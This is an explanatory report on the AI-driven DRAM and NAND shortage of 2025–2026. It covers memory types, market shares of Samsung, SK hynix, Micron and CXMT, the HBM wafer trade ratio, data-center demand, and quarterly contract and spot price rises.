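# The AI-driven memory shortage of August 2026: device prices, iPhone 18 Pro chips and Chinese memory

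## What is DRAM, and who makes it?

In 2026 companies building AI data centers bought so much of the world's memory output that phone and laptop makers paid far more for memory chips and could not always get enough. On 30 July Samsung Electronics, the largest memory maker, told analysts that it expected the shortage to deepen in 2027 and continue into 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics*. On 4 August *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026) relayed a *Nikkei Asia* report that the three PC makers had begun putting small quantities of Chinese memory into some budget notebooks sold outside the United States. On 6 August the journalist Tim Culpan reported that about $1 billion worth of unfinished Apple processors were piling up at the chip manufacturer TSMC for lack of memory, according to MacRumors' *Apple Scrambling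 to Secure Memory Ahead of iPhone 18 Pro Launch* (2026). The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo disputed this on 10 August, in a post included in MacTrast's *DRAM Shortage Spurs Apple to Cut Back on Its 2026 Hardware Shipments* (2026).

### Working memory and storage

Most of this news concerned DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of computers and phones. When someone opens an app, the device copies the program and the data it needs from storage into DRAM, where the processor can reach them quickly. A DRAM cell usually consists of a capacitor, which represents a 1 or a 0 by whether it holds an electric charge, and a transistor that controls access to it. The charge leaks, so circuits rewrite every cell many times a second, which is why the memory is called "dynamic". DRAM loses its contents when the power goes off.

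Devices store photos, apps and the operating system on NAND flash, which keeps its contents without power. NAND is slower than DRAM and costs much less per gigabyte, so a phone might have 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of NAND. Shops sometimes call both "memory", but neither can replace the other. A phone with too little DRAM closes apps in the background, and a laptop slows down as it moves data to and from storage. If a device has too little NAND, its owner runs out of room for files. NAND also became scarce and more expensive from late 2025, according to IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), an early analysis by a market research firm.

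### DDR5, LPDDR5X and HBM

All DRAM stores bits in much the same way, but the types differ in speed, power use and how the chips connect to a processor.

Desktop PCs, many laptops and most servers use DDR5. Its chips usually sit on modules, small circuit boards that plug into the machine, so the owner can often add more memory. Servers use registered modules (RDIMMs), which have an extra chip that steadies the signals and allows more memory per processor. Makers of cheaper or long-lived equipment still buy the older generations, DDR4 and DDR3.

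Phones and thin laptops use a low-power type of DRAM called LPDDR, and LPDDR5X is a current version. Manufacturers solder this memory to the main board or package it with the processor, which saves space and battery power but prevents owners from adding more later.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips. Chip companies place these stacks right beside an AI processor, and each stack carries data over a thousand or more parallel connections. AI companies want HBM for its higher bandwidth and lower energy use, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM3E was the main version on sale in mid-2026, and its successor, HBM4, began shipping in volume in the second half of the year.

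AI servers need DDR5 and LPDDR5 for their general-purpose processors, as well as HBM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026). Phone makers therefore compete with data centers for the same kind of chips, and those chips also compete with HBM for factory capacity.

### Wafers, bits and factories

Memory makers build DRAM on wafers, thin discs of silicon 30 centimeters across. Machines lay down material, print patterns on it with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, repeating this for each layer over months. The maker then tests the wafer, cuts it into many hundreds of chips and packages those that work.

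Because chips come in different sizes, the industry counts its output in bits. Eight bits make a byte, so a phone with 12 gigabytes of DRAM holds 96 gigabits, the content of six chips of 16 gigabits each. For a whole factory the sum is:

Output in bits = wafers × working chips per wafer × bits per chip

A maker can therefore raise output without a new building by reducing the number of faulty chips or by moving to a newer node, a manufacturing generation whose smaller cells fit more bits on the same wafer. Both take time, and switching a production line to a new node can temporarily reduce its output. In December 2025, IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026, which it called below historical norms. A maker can also change which type of memory it makes, but a wafer used for HBM can't be used for LPDDR5X.

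Making more wafers requires more factory space, which takes years to add. A company has to put up a building with a cleanroom (a hall with almost no dust in the air), then install the machines and tune them until enough chips work. Samsung said on its July call that it takes more than three and a half years from the start of construction to produce the first wafers, The Asia Business Daily reported. At that pace, a factory begun in October 2025, when the shortage set in, would produce its first wafers in the spring of 2029 at the earliest. Relief before then depends on factories that companies had already started. CSIS expects Micron's two new plants in Idaho to open in 2027 at the earliest. The research firm Counterpoint expects the main new factories in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report. To deal with the delay, Samsung builds cleanrooms ahead of demand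 and adds the machines when orders justify them.

### The four largest makers

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long dominated the DRAM market. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world. The latest estimates of their market shares are for the third quarter of 2026. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported Counterpoint Research's estimates, released in early November, in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported those of TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, around 1 December. TrendForce's figure for CXMT is for the second quarter and comes from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). The figures for a year earlier come from Counterpoint's *Global DRAM and HBM Market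 Share* (2026).

| Maker | Country | Counterpoint, Q3 2025 | Counterpoint, Q3 2026 | TrendForce, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 38% | 37.8% |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 33% | 29% | 28.7% |
| Micron | United States | 26% | 21% | 20.6% |
| CXMT | China | 5% | 9% | 9.5% (Q2) |

CXMT's own accounts fit these estimates. It reported third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.5 billion at the late July exchange rate), which is 9% of TrendForce's figure of $192.6 billion for the whole industry.

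The three older makers' share of the market fell from 92% in the third quarter of 2025 to 88% a year later, according to Counterpoint, though press reports in 2026 often put it at 90% or 95%. Most of the lost share went to CXMT. The company listed its shares in Shanghai on 27 July 2026, and they rose more than 500% on the first day, but Ang (2026), in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, found experts split on whether the shortage had lifted CXMT only temporarily. The US Defense Department lists CXMT as a company with links to China's military, which matters to any American firm thinking of buying from it.

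These shares all measure revenue, which is a poor guide to chip output when prices change quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the industry's shipments grew by about 4% in bits, while its revenue reached nearly five times the level of a year before. Companies that sell more expensive chips also have a larger share of revenue than of bits. HBM is the clearest example. In the second quarter, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, leaving no measurable share for CXMT. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's overall share may fall further as its rivals ship more HBM4, which could happen even if CXMT makes as many chips as before.

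A few Taiwanese companies account for most of the rest. Nanya, the largest, has about 2% of the market. Nanya and Winbond mainly sell older types such as DDR4 and DDR3, and their sales have grown quickly because the big makers are phasing those types out.

### How memory is sold

Large device makers buy most of their memory under contract. They agree with the memory maker on a contract price for a period, usually a quarter, and the chips arrive over the following weeks. The talks can run far into the quarter. By early May 2026, Samsung and Micron had quoted prices for second-quarter phone memory, while SK hynix and CXMT had offered only tentative ones, according to TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* (2026). Ten days later, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) put the final settlement in late May. A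 phone maker may have built phones for nearly two months before it knew what their memory cost.

Smaller manufacturers, module assemblers and traders buy DRAM for immediate delivery on the spot market, where prices change daily. News stories often quote the spot price because it is public, but it can diverge from contract prices. In early May 2026, TrendForce was revising contract prices upward even though the spot market was sluggish, so HP or Apple may not pay less when spot prices fall.

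Long-term agreements, a third arrangement, became more common during the shortage. They commit a memory maker and a buyer to volumes over several years. Evertiq, citing TrendForce's figures, reported that price ceilings in these agreements applied to nearly half of the volume customers were buying by late 2026. The large North American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements and then ordered additional server modules.

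This helps explain how a very large customer can run short. An ordinary quarterly contract doesn't reserve supply for the next quarter. When demand exceeds output, the memory maker decides each customer's allocation, the amount of memory it gets. In February 2026, TrendForce observed that cloud companies were willing to pay more to secure supply, so other buyers had to match their prices to keep their allocations, I-Connect007 reported. A buyer that refuses has few alternatives. Switching suppliers requires qualification, the tests a device maker runs before it accepts a new chip. HP had begun testing CXMT's memory by February, and several PC makers finished their tests only around the middle of the year, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*. Even then, CXMT would not take bookings beyond the current quarter. A manufacturer also can't use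 just any available DRAM, since a phone built around LPDDR5X can't take a DDR5 module.

In December 2025, IDC thought Apple's cash and long-term supply agreements let it secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead. If Saleem is right in *Apple is in for a sticker shock in Q3* that Apple no longer buys memory on contracts of a year or longer, it had lost much of that protection by the summer. Micron, which Culpan named as Apple's largest source of DRAM, also had little to spare because it had reportedly sold its capacity through 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *$1 billion of iPhone 18 Pro chips 'on the shelves awaiting packaging'* (2026).

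On Apple's 30 July call, transcribed in *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026), chief executive Tim Cook said that the DRAM market had primarily three suppliers and that more would help. But he said Apple's main constraint was the availability of the advanced nodes on which outside manufacturers make its processors, which he attributed to iPhone and Mac sales well above Apple's forecast. When an analyst asked whether Apple would sign multi-year memory agreements, Cook talked about pricing instead of answering.

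### From October 2025 to August 2026

- Mid-October 2025: The shortage begins to accelerate, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC warns PC market could shrink up to 9 percent in 2026*.
- 26 November 2025: TrendForce (2025) reports that DRAM makers have almost used up their stocks and forecasts a rapid rise in contract prices.
- February 2026: *Nikkei Asia* reports that HP has started qualifying CXMT's memory, a story relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *HP, Dell, Acer and Asus Mull Using Chinese Memory Chips*. On 26 February IDC (2026) calls the outlook for PCs and phones worse than its most pessimistic scenario of December.
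- About 1 May 2026: A Samsung executive tells analysts that "our supply falls far short of customer demand" and that orders for 2027 point to a wider gap, according to Cyprus Mail's *Samsung reports record profit as chip income jumps 49-fold on AI boom* (2026).
- 30 July 2026: Samsung extends its forecast of shortages into 2028. Apple warns the same day that supply constraints on the iPhone, Mac and iPad will increase significantly by September.
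- 4 to 10 August 2026: Reports appear of CXMT memory in HP, Asus and Acer notebooks and of Apple processors waiting at TSMC. Kuo disputes the report about Apple.

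## Why do AI data centers leave less memory for phones and laptops?

Phone and laptop memory uses the same supply of wafers and cleanrooms as HBM and server memory, so large orders from AI companies leave less factory space for phone and laptop memory. HBM worsens the shortage because each bit takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5.

### What an AI model keeps in memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that its developers adjust during training. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up a terabyte, as much DRAM as 83 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Micron's 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes, so the weights alone would require 28 stacks. Many large models use only some of their weights at each step, but the rest have to stay quickly accessible because the next step may use them.

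The processor, usually a graphics processor (GPU), reads the model's weights from memory again for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If the weights arrive too slowly, this expensive chip sits idle. One HBM3E chip can deliver 256 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8 for a DDR5 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August. A researcher told Scientific American that even with the best HBM, the memory close to the processor is 10 to 100 times smaller than large models need. Operators therefore spread a model over many processors, each with its own HBM stacks.

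The model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. For every token in a conversation it stores intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for the next token. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number:

80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte per token

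At 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a book, the context takes up 33 gigabytes, nearly a whole HBM4 stack. Some newer designs compress the context. A thousand users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own context, so memory use grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations.

Agents add to both. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs and checking the results, and its context can grow with every step. In Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), from March, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that AI needs more memory partly because of longer contexts, longer chains of reasoning and teams of agents. He also said that data centers were moving KV caches onto solid-state drives, which are made of NAND, and that this was speeding up demand for storage chips.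 In June Micron added that agents need racks of ordinary processors to run their programs and racks of storage to hold their context.

Training also needs a lot of memory, since the processors must hold extra numbers for each weight while they adjust it, and developers save copies of the model along the way. But a training run ends, while a popular model runs continuously for as long as people use it. Taiwan's *Commercial Times* projected that cloud companies would use about 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). Half of that was for running models at Google, Amazon and OpenAI, including a reserve as large as the working memory itself, and about a sixth was for training the next models. These numbers are rough, since the newspaper cited unnamed industry experts.

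### Three kinds of memory in one data center

Futurum Group's *Can Micron’s Modular Memory Upgrade Help NVIDIA’s CPUs Outperform?* describes three tiers of memory in an AI data center: HBM beside the GPUs, low-power DRAM beside the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that work with them, and DDR5 modules in ordinary servers.

Micron adapted low-power DRAM, the type used in phones, for servers because it uses a third of the power of DDR5 modules. Micron's newest server module holds 256 gigabytes and allows up to 2 terabytes per CPU, four times as much as a year earlier. A CPU with 2 terabytes uses as much low-power DRAM as about 170 phones.

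DDR5 demand grew when AI companies turned from training models to running them for large numbers of users. In the last quarter of 2025, cloud companies expanded their building plans from AI servers to general-purpose ones and began ordering server memory modules of many sizes as well as the largest, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). The added orders drove up contract prices for ordinary DRAM. By June, Micron expected the industry's server shipments to grow nearly 20% in 2026, with shipments of servers without AI processors growing around 15% and shipments of AI servers growing faster.

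### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is the wafer area that one bit of HBM takes, divided by the area that one bit of DDR5 takes. At an investor conference in August 2026, Micron executive vice president Sumit Sadana said that making 100 bits of HBM3E means giving up about 300 bits of DDR, a ratio of 3 to 1, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026). He said the ratio would get close to 4 to 1 with HBM4E, which Micron plans to produce in volume in 2027. Another Micron executive had said "more than three times" in remarks summarized by S&P Global (2026) in June.

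HBM takes up more silicon per gigabit than ordinary memory, partly because of its design. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, which are sections that can work at the same time, while a DDR5 chip has 32. The banks need wiring and power. The chips in a stack also need vertical connections through the silicon, which take up space that could have held memory cells. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compared two older SK hynix products and found 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter in a DDR4 chip and 0.16 in an HBM3 chip, so the HBM needed 1.85 times the area for the same capacity.

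That is well short of 3. The products differ by a generation from those Micron compared, and faulty stacks probably explain some of the remaining gap. If each of the 12 layers in a stack had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, only 78% of stacks would work.

Almost all the published ratios come from Micron, which benefits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce. But its rival Samsung described the same trend on its earnings call of 29 October. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*, reported that HBM4E and the later HBM5 will have larger chips and many more layers of metal wiring, which will raise the ratio further. The *Commercial Times* projection already used 4 to 1 for all HBM in December 2025, which looks too high for a year when much of the HBM on sale was still HBM3E.

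For an example, take a factory that processes 100 wafers a month, all of them DDR5, and count the bits on one DDR5 wafer as one unit. The factory makes 100 units. Then it moves 10 wafers to HBM at a ratio of 3 to 1:

- DDR5 output falls from 100 units to 90, or by 10%.
- The 10 HBM wafers yield 10 ÷ 3 = 3.3 units.
- Total output falls from 100 units to 93.3, or by about 6.7%.

With h for the share of wafers that go to HBM and r for the trade ratio, the general formula is:

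Total bits, compared with a factory that makes only DDR5 = (1 − h) + h ÷ r

The ratio matters because AI companies order HBM by the gigabyte. In the example, moving ten wafers to HBM takes ten wafers away from DDR5 at any ratio, but at 4 to 1 the factory would have to move 13.3 wafers to supply the same 3.3 units of HBM. In mid-2026, CSIS expected that a single Nvidia processor could carry 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027. At 3 to 1, making that much HBM takes the same wafer area as 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

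Samsung's executive vice president Kim Taewoo said that HBM took about 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity and would take nearly 30% in 2027. *三星高管：预计明年HBM将占DRAM全球产能近三成* (东方财富网, 2026) dates his remarks to 29 September 2026. *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%* (卜, 2026), a Chinese report on the remarks, also relayed industry estimates that Samsung would go from about 180,000 HBM wafers a month to about 250,000.

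If nothing else changed, Kim's forecast would leave ordinary DRAM with 70 of every 100 wafers instead of 80, a cut of 12.5%. 卜 suggests that the loss could be two to three times the change in HBM's share, or 20% to 30%. That seems to misuse the trade ratio, which measures how little HBM the wafers yield, not how many wafers ordinary DRAM loses.

In June, Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by 20% to 25% in 2026, more than IDC had forecast the previous December. So HBM mostly slows the growth in supply of ordinary DRAM, at a time when servers need much more of it. Memory makers also can't switch all their lines to HBM at will. According to SemiAnalysis, the main bottleneck in converting ordinary DRAM capacity is the machines that make HBM's vertical connections.

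### Server memory against phone memory

In 2026, ordinary server memory became at least as strong a competitor as HBM for wafers that could otherwise make phone and laptop memory, because manufacturers earned more per wafer from server memory.

At a trade ratio of 3 to 1, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Tom's Hardware put its price at about five times that of DDR5, well above that level. But the three large makers set HBM prices once a year, while contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by more than 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. If HBM cost five times as much as DDR5 before that increase and its own price did not change, it cost only about 2.6 times as much afterwards. TrendForce calculated revenue per wafer from chip sizes, yields and prices, and found that 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules had overtaken HBM that quarter.

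In July, Samsung and SK hynix were reportedly putting their flexible capacity into server DDR5 and other conventional memory, while still making the HBM they had promised to customers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). The trade ratio doesn't apply to this shift, because a wafer switched from phone memory to server DDR5 yields roughly as many bits as before, but those bits are no longer available for phones.

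High prices don't fully explain why memory went to data centers, because phone and PC makers were paying high prices too. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Micron unit that sells memory for phones and PCs had a gross margin of 79%, versus 74% at each of its two data center units. Yet it shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, while one of the data center units shipped more. In October, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* again described the client business as the only one that shipped less.

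One likely reason is that data center customers commit to large volumes years ahead. By February the largest AI hardware companies said they had secured chips as far out as 2028, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article reprinted in climateerinvest's *How and When the Memory Chip Shortage Will End* (2026). In July Samsung was moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, according to Chen's *Samsung* (2026). Phone and PC makers can sign such agreements too, but few can predict their sales that far ahead.

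HBM may again become more profitable than ordinary DRAM in 2027. 卜 cites a TrendForce forecast that HBM's average price will rise by 121%, and *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) reports that Micron expects the gap in profitability between ordinary DRAM and HBM to narrow. Makers would then have less reason to limit HBM production to the volumes they have already promised, and each additional wafer they moved to HBM would again yield two thirds fewer bits.

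### How much of the world's memory do data centers take?

Published estimates for 2026 run from 20% to 70%, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Commercial Times*, relayed by TrendForce | HBM and GDDR7 (a fast graphics memory) for AI, as a share of DRAM capacity | Nearly 20% in 2026 |
| Samsung, relayed by 卜 | HBM, as a share of DRAM wafer capacity | About 20% in September 2026, nearly 30% in 2027 |
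| Micron | All data centers, as a share of DRAM and NAND bits | Over 50% in 2026 |
| CSIS | All data centers, as a share of memory chips | 50% to 70% in 2026 |

The top of the range has the weakest support. CSIS attributes its numbers only to "some estimates", and another explainer from the think tank, *AI Has a Memory Problem*, gives roughly 70% as a projection. A *Wall Street Journal* report had the same number, according to the gaming site Tech4Gamers' *Data Centers Will Eat Up 70% Of Memory Chips Made This Year* (2026), so these mentions may well come from one estimate. Micron's "over 50%" is the safer figure because the company sells to every part of the market and says what it is counting.

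HBM can take 20% of DRAM wafers while data centers take 50% of DRAM bits, because data centers also use ordinary DRAM. Suppose 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers are used for HBM, and each yields a third as many bits as an ordinary wafer. If an ordinary wafer yields one unit of bits, the 80 ordinary wafers yield 80 units and the HBM wafers yield 6.7, or about 8% of the total. To get half of all DRAM bits, data centers would need 43.3 units, 36.7 of them from ordinary wafers. They would then use about 57 of the 100 wafers, 20 for HBM and 37 for DDR5 and low-power DRAM, leaving 43 for every phone, PC, car, games console and television. This rough calculation assumes that Micron's 50% figure, which covers DRAM and NAND, holds for DRAM alone, and that all ordinary DRAM has about the same density. It suggests that data centers take more wafers for ordinary memory than for HBM.

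Micron's revenue also shifted toward data centers. In the quarter from December to February, its two data center units brought in 56% of revenue and its mobile and client unit 32%. From June to August, according to figures 박 reported, the data center units brought in $34.3 billion of the $54.2 billion total, or 63%, and the mobile and client unit 24%. Revenue depends on prices as well as volume, so these percentages don't measure shares of output.

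It is less clear whether phones and laptops got less memory than in 2025 or only less than their makers wanted. If the industry made 123 bits of memory in 2026 for every 100 in 2025, and data centers took just over half, everyone else got a little over 60. Data centers took less than half in 2025, so everyone else got more than 50 that year, and possibly more than 60. Micron's shipments to phone and PC makers fell in at least some quarters, but Micron is only one of the suppliers.

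### The slump of 2022–23

Memory makers were also short of factories because of an earlier glut. Demand for phones and PCs dropped after the pandemic while the factories kept running, and by the first quarter of 2023 there were 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). *The Chip Insider* described the later shortage as in some ways a "classic reversal" of that glut. The large makers lost money on memory in 2023 and cut both output and investment.

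Chipmakers' reluctance to start new factories in early 2023 fits the timing of the shortage. At Samsung's pace of more than three and a half years, a factory begun then would have started producing in the second half of 2026. Even with high prices, the industry stayed wary of building too much because a glut could follow once demand cooled, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an analysis from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

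But the slump can't have caused the shortage by itself. Inventories were back to normal in 2024, and the shortage didn't begin until October 2025, when AI companies' orders were growing quickly. Low investment left the industry without spare capacity, but that would have mattered much less if demand had grown at its usual pace.

Some limits on supply have little to do with the slump. In March Micron said that each new manufacturing generation was adding fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones had. In June it said that the obstacles to new factories included a lack of skilled construction workers, slow permits and the need for more electricity. It also said that some companies were converting NAND cleanrooms to DRAM, which helps explain why storage became scarce along with working memory.

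### Stockpiling and double ordering

When buyers fear a shortage, they order more than they need. Some place the same order with two suppliers and plan to cancel one (double ordering), while others fill their warehouses. Both make demand look larger than it is. If every buyer held four more weeks' worth of memory than usual, the extra stock would take nearly 8% of a year's output (4 ÷ 52), more than the total bits lost in the example of moving 10% of wafers to HBM.

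Some buyers did stockpile memory. Apacer, a Taiwanese company that assembles chips into memory modules, had built up $383 million worth of memory by July 2026 and was raising another $124 million to secure supply (Uko, 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Its chief executive thought deliveries to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027, so buying early was reasonable. CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by buyers ranging from street traders to large manufacturers, in markets from Shenzhen to California, but gives no amounts.

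The evidence suggests that the largest buyers are not stockpiling memory. In June, Micron raised its forecast for 2026 server sales but slightly lowered its forecast for growth in the amount of DRAM per server. It said customers were spreading a tight allocation over more machines, which they would have little need to do if they had large stockpiles. Micron's new multi-year contracts also make double ordering expensive because customers must pay for the agreed volumes whether or not they take them, but the contracts signed by June covered only about a fifth of its DRAM. Memory makers also have an interest in describing demand as real.

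Chips weren't piling up at Micron, either. Its inventory rose by only $62 million, to $8.3 billion, in the quarter to February. How much of the demand was duplicated is unknown, because only the buyers know which orders they would cancel.

### The end of DDR4 and DDR3

As the large memory makers moved away from DDR4 and DDR3, companies that make televisions, routers, industrial equipment and older PC designs had fewer suppliers and paid higher prices. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 68% at Nanya and 76% at Winbond, mostly because of higher contract prices for these older types of memory, according to TrendForce figures reported by Evertiq.

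Together the two companies sold $3.6 billion of DRAM in that quarter, a little over 2% of the industry's revenue. Even older types of memory became expensive because manufacturers were retiring them. This explains little of the shortage of LPDDR5X for phones, because a line that stops making DDR4 can make newer memory, usually with more bits per wafer. Micron even began making DDR4 on a newer process in Virginia, for cars, medical devices and other products that stay on sale for many years.

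### AI's part in the shortage

Analysts mostly name AI as the main cause of the shortage. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* attributed the price surge of late 2025 "largely" to the AI industry's demand for HBM. That explanation seems too narrow, given how much cloud companies were then spending on ordinary server modules. TrendForce, quoted by SemiMedia, attributed the current upswing more broadly to AI infrastructure, and the 2017 to 2019 upswing to general data center expansion.

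Micron expected data centers to take more than half of the memory industry's bits in 2026, and more than twice as many bits as they took in 2024. That two-year increase therefore equals at least a quarter of the industry's 2026 output, a larger figure than any supporting the other explanations. The whole industry's growth from 2025 to 2026 equals less than a fifth of that output.

Even without AI, some of that quarter would have gone to data centers. In March, Micron attributed demand for traditional servers both to AI agents and to companies replacing old machines, without saying how much came from each. AI very probably caused most of the rise in demand, but the evidence doesn't support an exact percentage.

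## How did memory prices rise, and how do they reach shop prices?

By late 2026, DRAM sold under contract cost roughly four times as much as a year earlier. Laptop prices rise by a smaller proportion because memory is only one of a laptop's parts. The increase also takes months to reach shops, since makers and retailers first sell what they bought at the old prices.

### Contract prices since mid-2025

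TrendForce forecasts how much contract prices will change from one quarter to the next, and revises its forecasts while buyers and sellers negotiate. The table gives its latest available figure for each quarter. The DRAM column covers conventional DRAM, TrendForce's term for all DRAM except HBM.

| Quarter | DRAM except HBM | PC DRAM | LPDDR5X | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +10–15% | +8–13% | – | – |
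| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | – | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | over +100% | about +90% | +55–60% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | – | +78–83% | +70–75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | low to moderate | +8–13% (all phone DRAM) | +10–15% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | +13–18% | slower than Q3 (all phone DRAM) | +8–13% |

Memory prices rose modestly at first, in the summer of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* and, for PCs, Dataquest's *Transition between DRAM generations drives diverging 3Q25 price trends*. The exception was DDR4 for consumer devices, which rose 40% to 45% because the large makers were phasing it out. TrendForce then greatly underestimated the autumn increases. It had forecast a rise of 8% to 13% for the fourth quarter, and raised this to 18% to 23% at the end of October in its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025).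 Four weeks later it expected 45% to 50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

Every type of memory had its largest quarterly price increase on record in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). PC makers couldn't get all the DRAM they wanted, and EMSNow relayed forecasts that PC DRAM prices would more than double in three months and LPDDR5X prices would rise by about 90%. For the second quarter, Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* reported a forecast that NAND prices would rise faster than DRAM prices. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), a blog summary of TrendForce's research, gives a figure for LPDDR5X in that quarter.

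Price growth slowed in the third quarter because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The size of the slowdown is less clear. Li (2026), in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, reported that suppliers had signalled increases of around 30%, about twice TrendForce's forecast. DRAM industry revenue grew by 24.5% that quarter while bit shipments grew by about 4%, so the average price per bit, including HBM, rose by about 20%.

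Evertiq (2026) reported a forecast that DRAM prices would rise in the fourth quarter (*AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*). *10월 D램 가격 5.7% 상승…낸드는 보합 전환* (전, 2026) attributed a slightly larger increase in PC DRAM prices to Samsung and SK hynix moving production lines to HBM and server memory. Korean output of PC DRAM could fall by 20% to more than 40% in 2027. TrendForce had also forecast that NAND prices would rise 15% to 20%, but it lowered that forecast in November after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for storage drives (권, 2026, *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*).

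Quarterly increases multiply. Taking the middle of each range, the DRAM price in the fourth quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier, was:

1.925 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 = 4.0 times as high

Starting from the second quarter of 2025, the result is 6.7 times. NAND cost about 3.4 times as much at the end of 2026 as a year before, and LPDDR5X had reached 3.8 times its late 2025 price by the third quarter. Chained forecasts can drift from what buyers paid, but revenue figures offer a rough check. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the chained forecasts show DRAM prices rising 5.3 times, while the industry's revenue, including HBM, rose nearly fivefold. Because the makers also shipped more bits, the true price increase was probably somewhat smaller than the forecasts suggest.

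### Monthly and spot prices

News stories about "the DRAM price" often refer to one type of chip, an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip for PCs. Its average contract price was $26.00 in September 2026, $27.50 in October and $28 in November. The November price comes from Eastmoney's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026), which also reports that the price rose 50% in July 2025 alone. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by only 10% to 15% on average over the whole third quarter of that year. DDR4 prices can therefore move very differently from prices for the DDR5 or LPDDR5X in a new laptop.

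The NAND price that usually makes headlines is a poor guide to the cost of a laptop's drive. It is the contract price of a 128-gigabit chip used in memory cards and USB sticks. That price fell by 8% in November to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months. The chip had become so expensive and scarce that customers switched to other types of NAND, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). The 128-gigabit chip holds 16 gigabytes, so its contract price was $1.76 per gigabyte. A 512-gigabit chip cost $13.79 on the spot market in late November, or 22 cents per gigabyte.

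On 27 November the same DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on the spot market, about 50% more than its contract price. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $60.33, or about $30 per gigabyte, so the older DDR4 cost more per gigabyte. Both prices were falling slightly. 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*, described sellers cutting prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further cuts. Few chips are sold on the spot market. In August, buyers and sellers couldn't agree on prices and traded little, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026). Spot prices can still give an early sign of where contract prices are heading. NAND spot prices had dropped by about 20% before the contract price fell by 8%.

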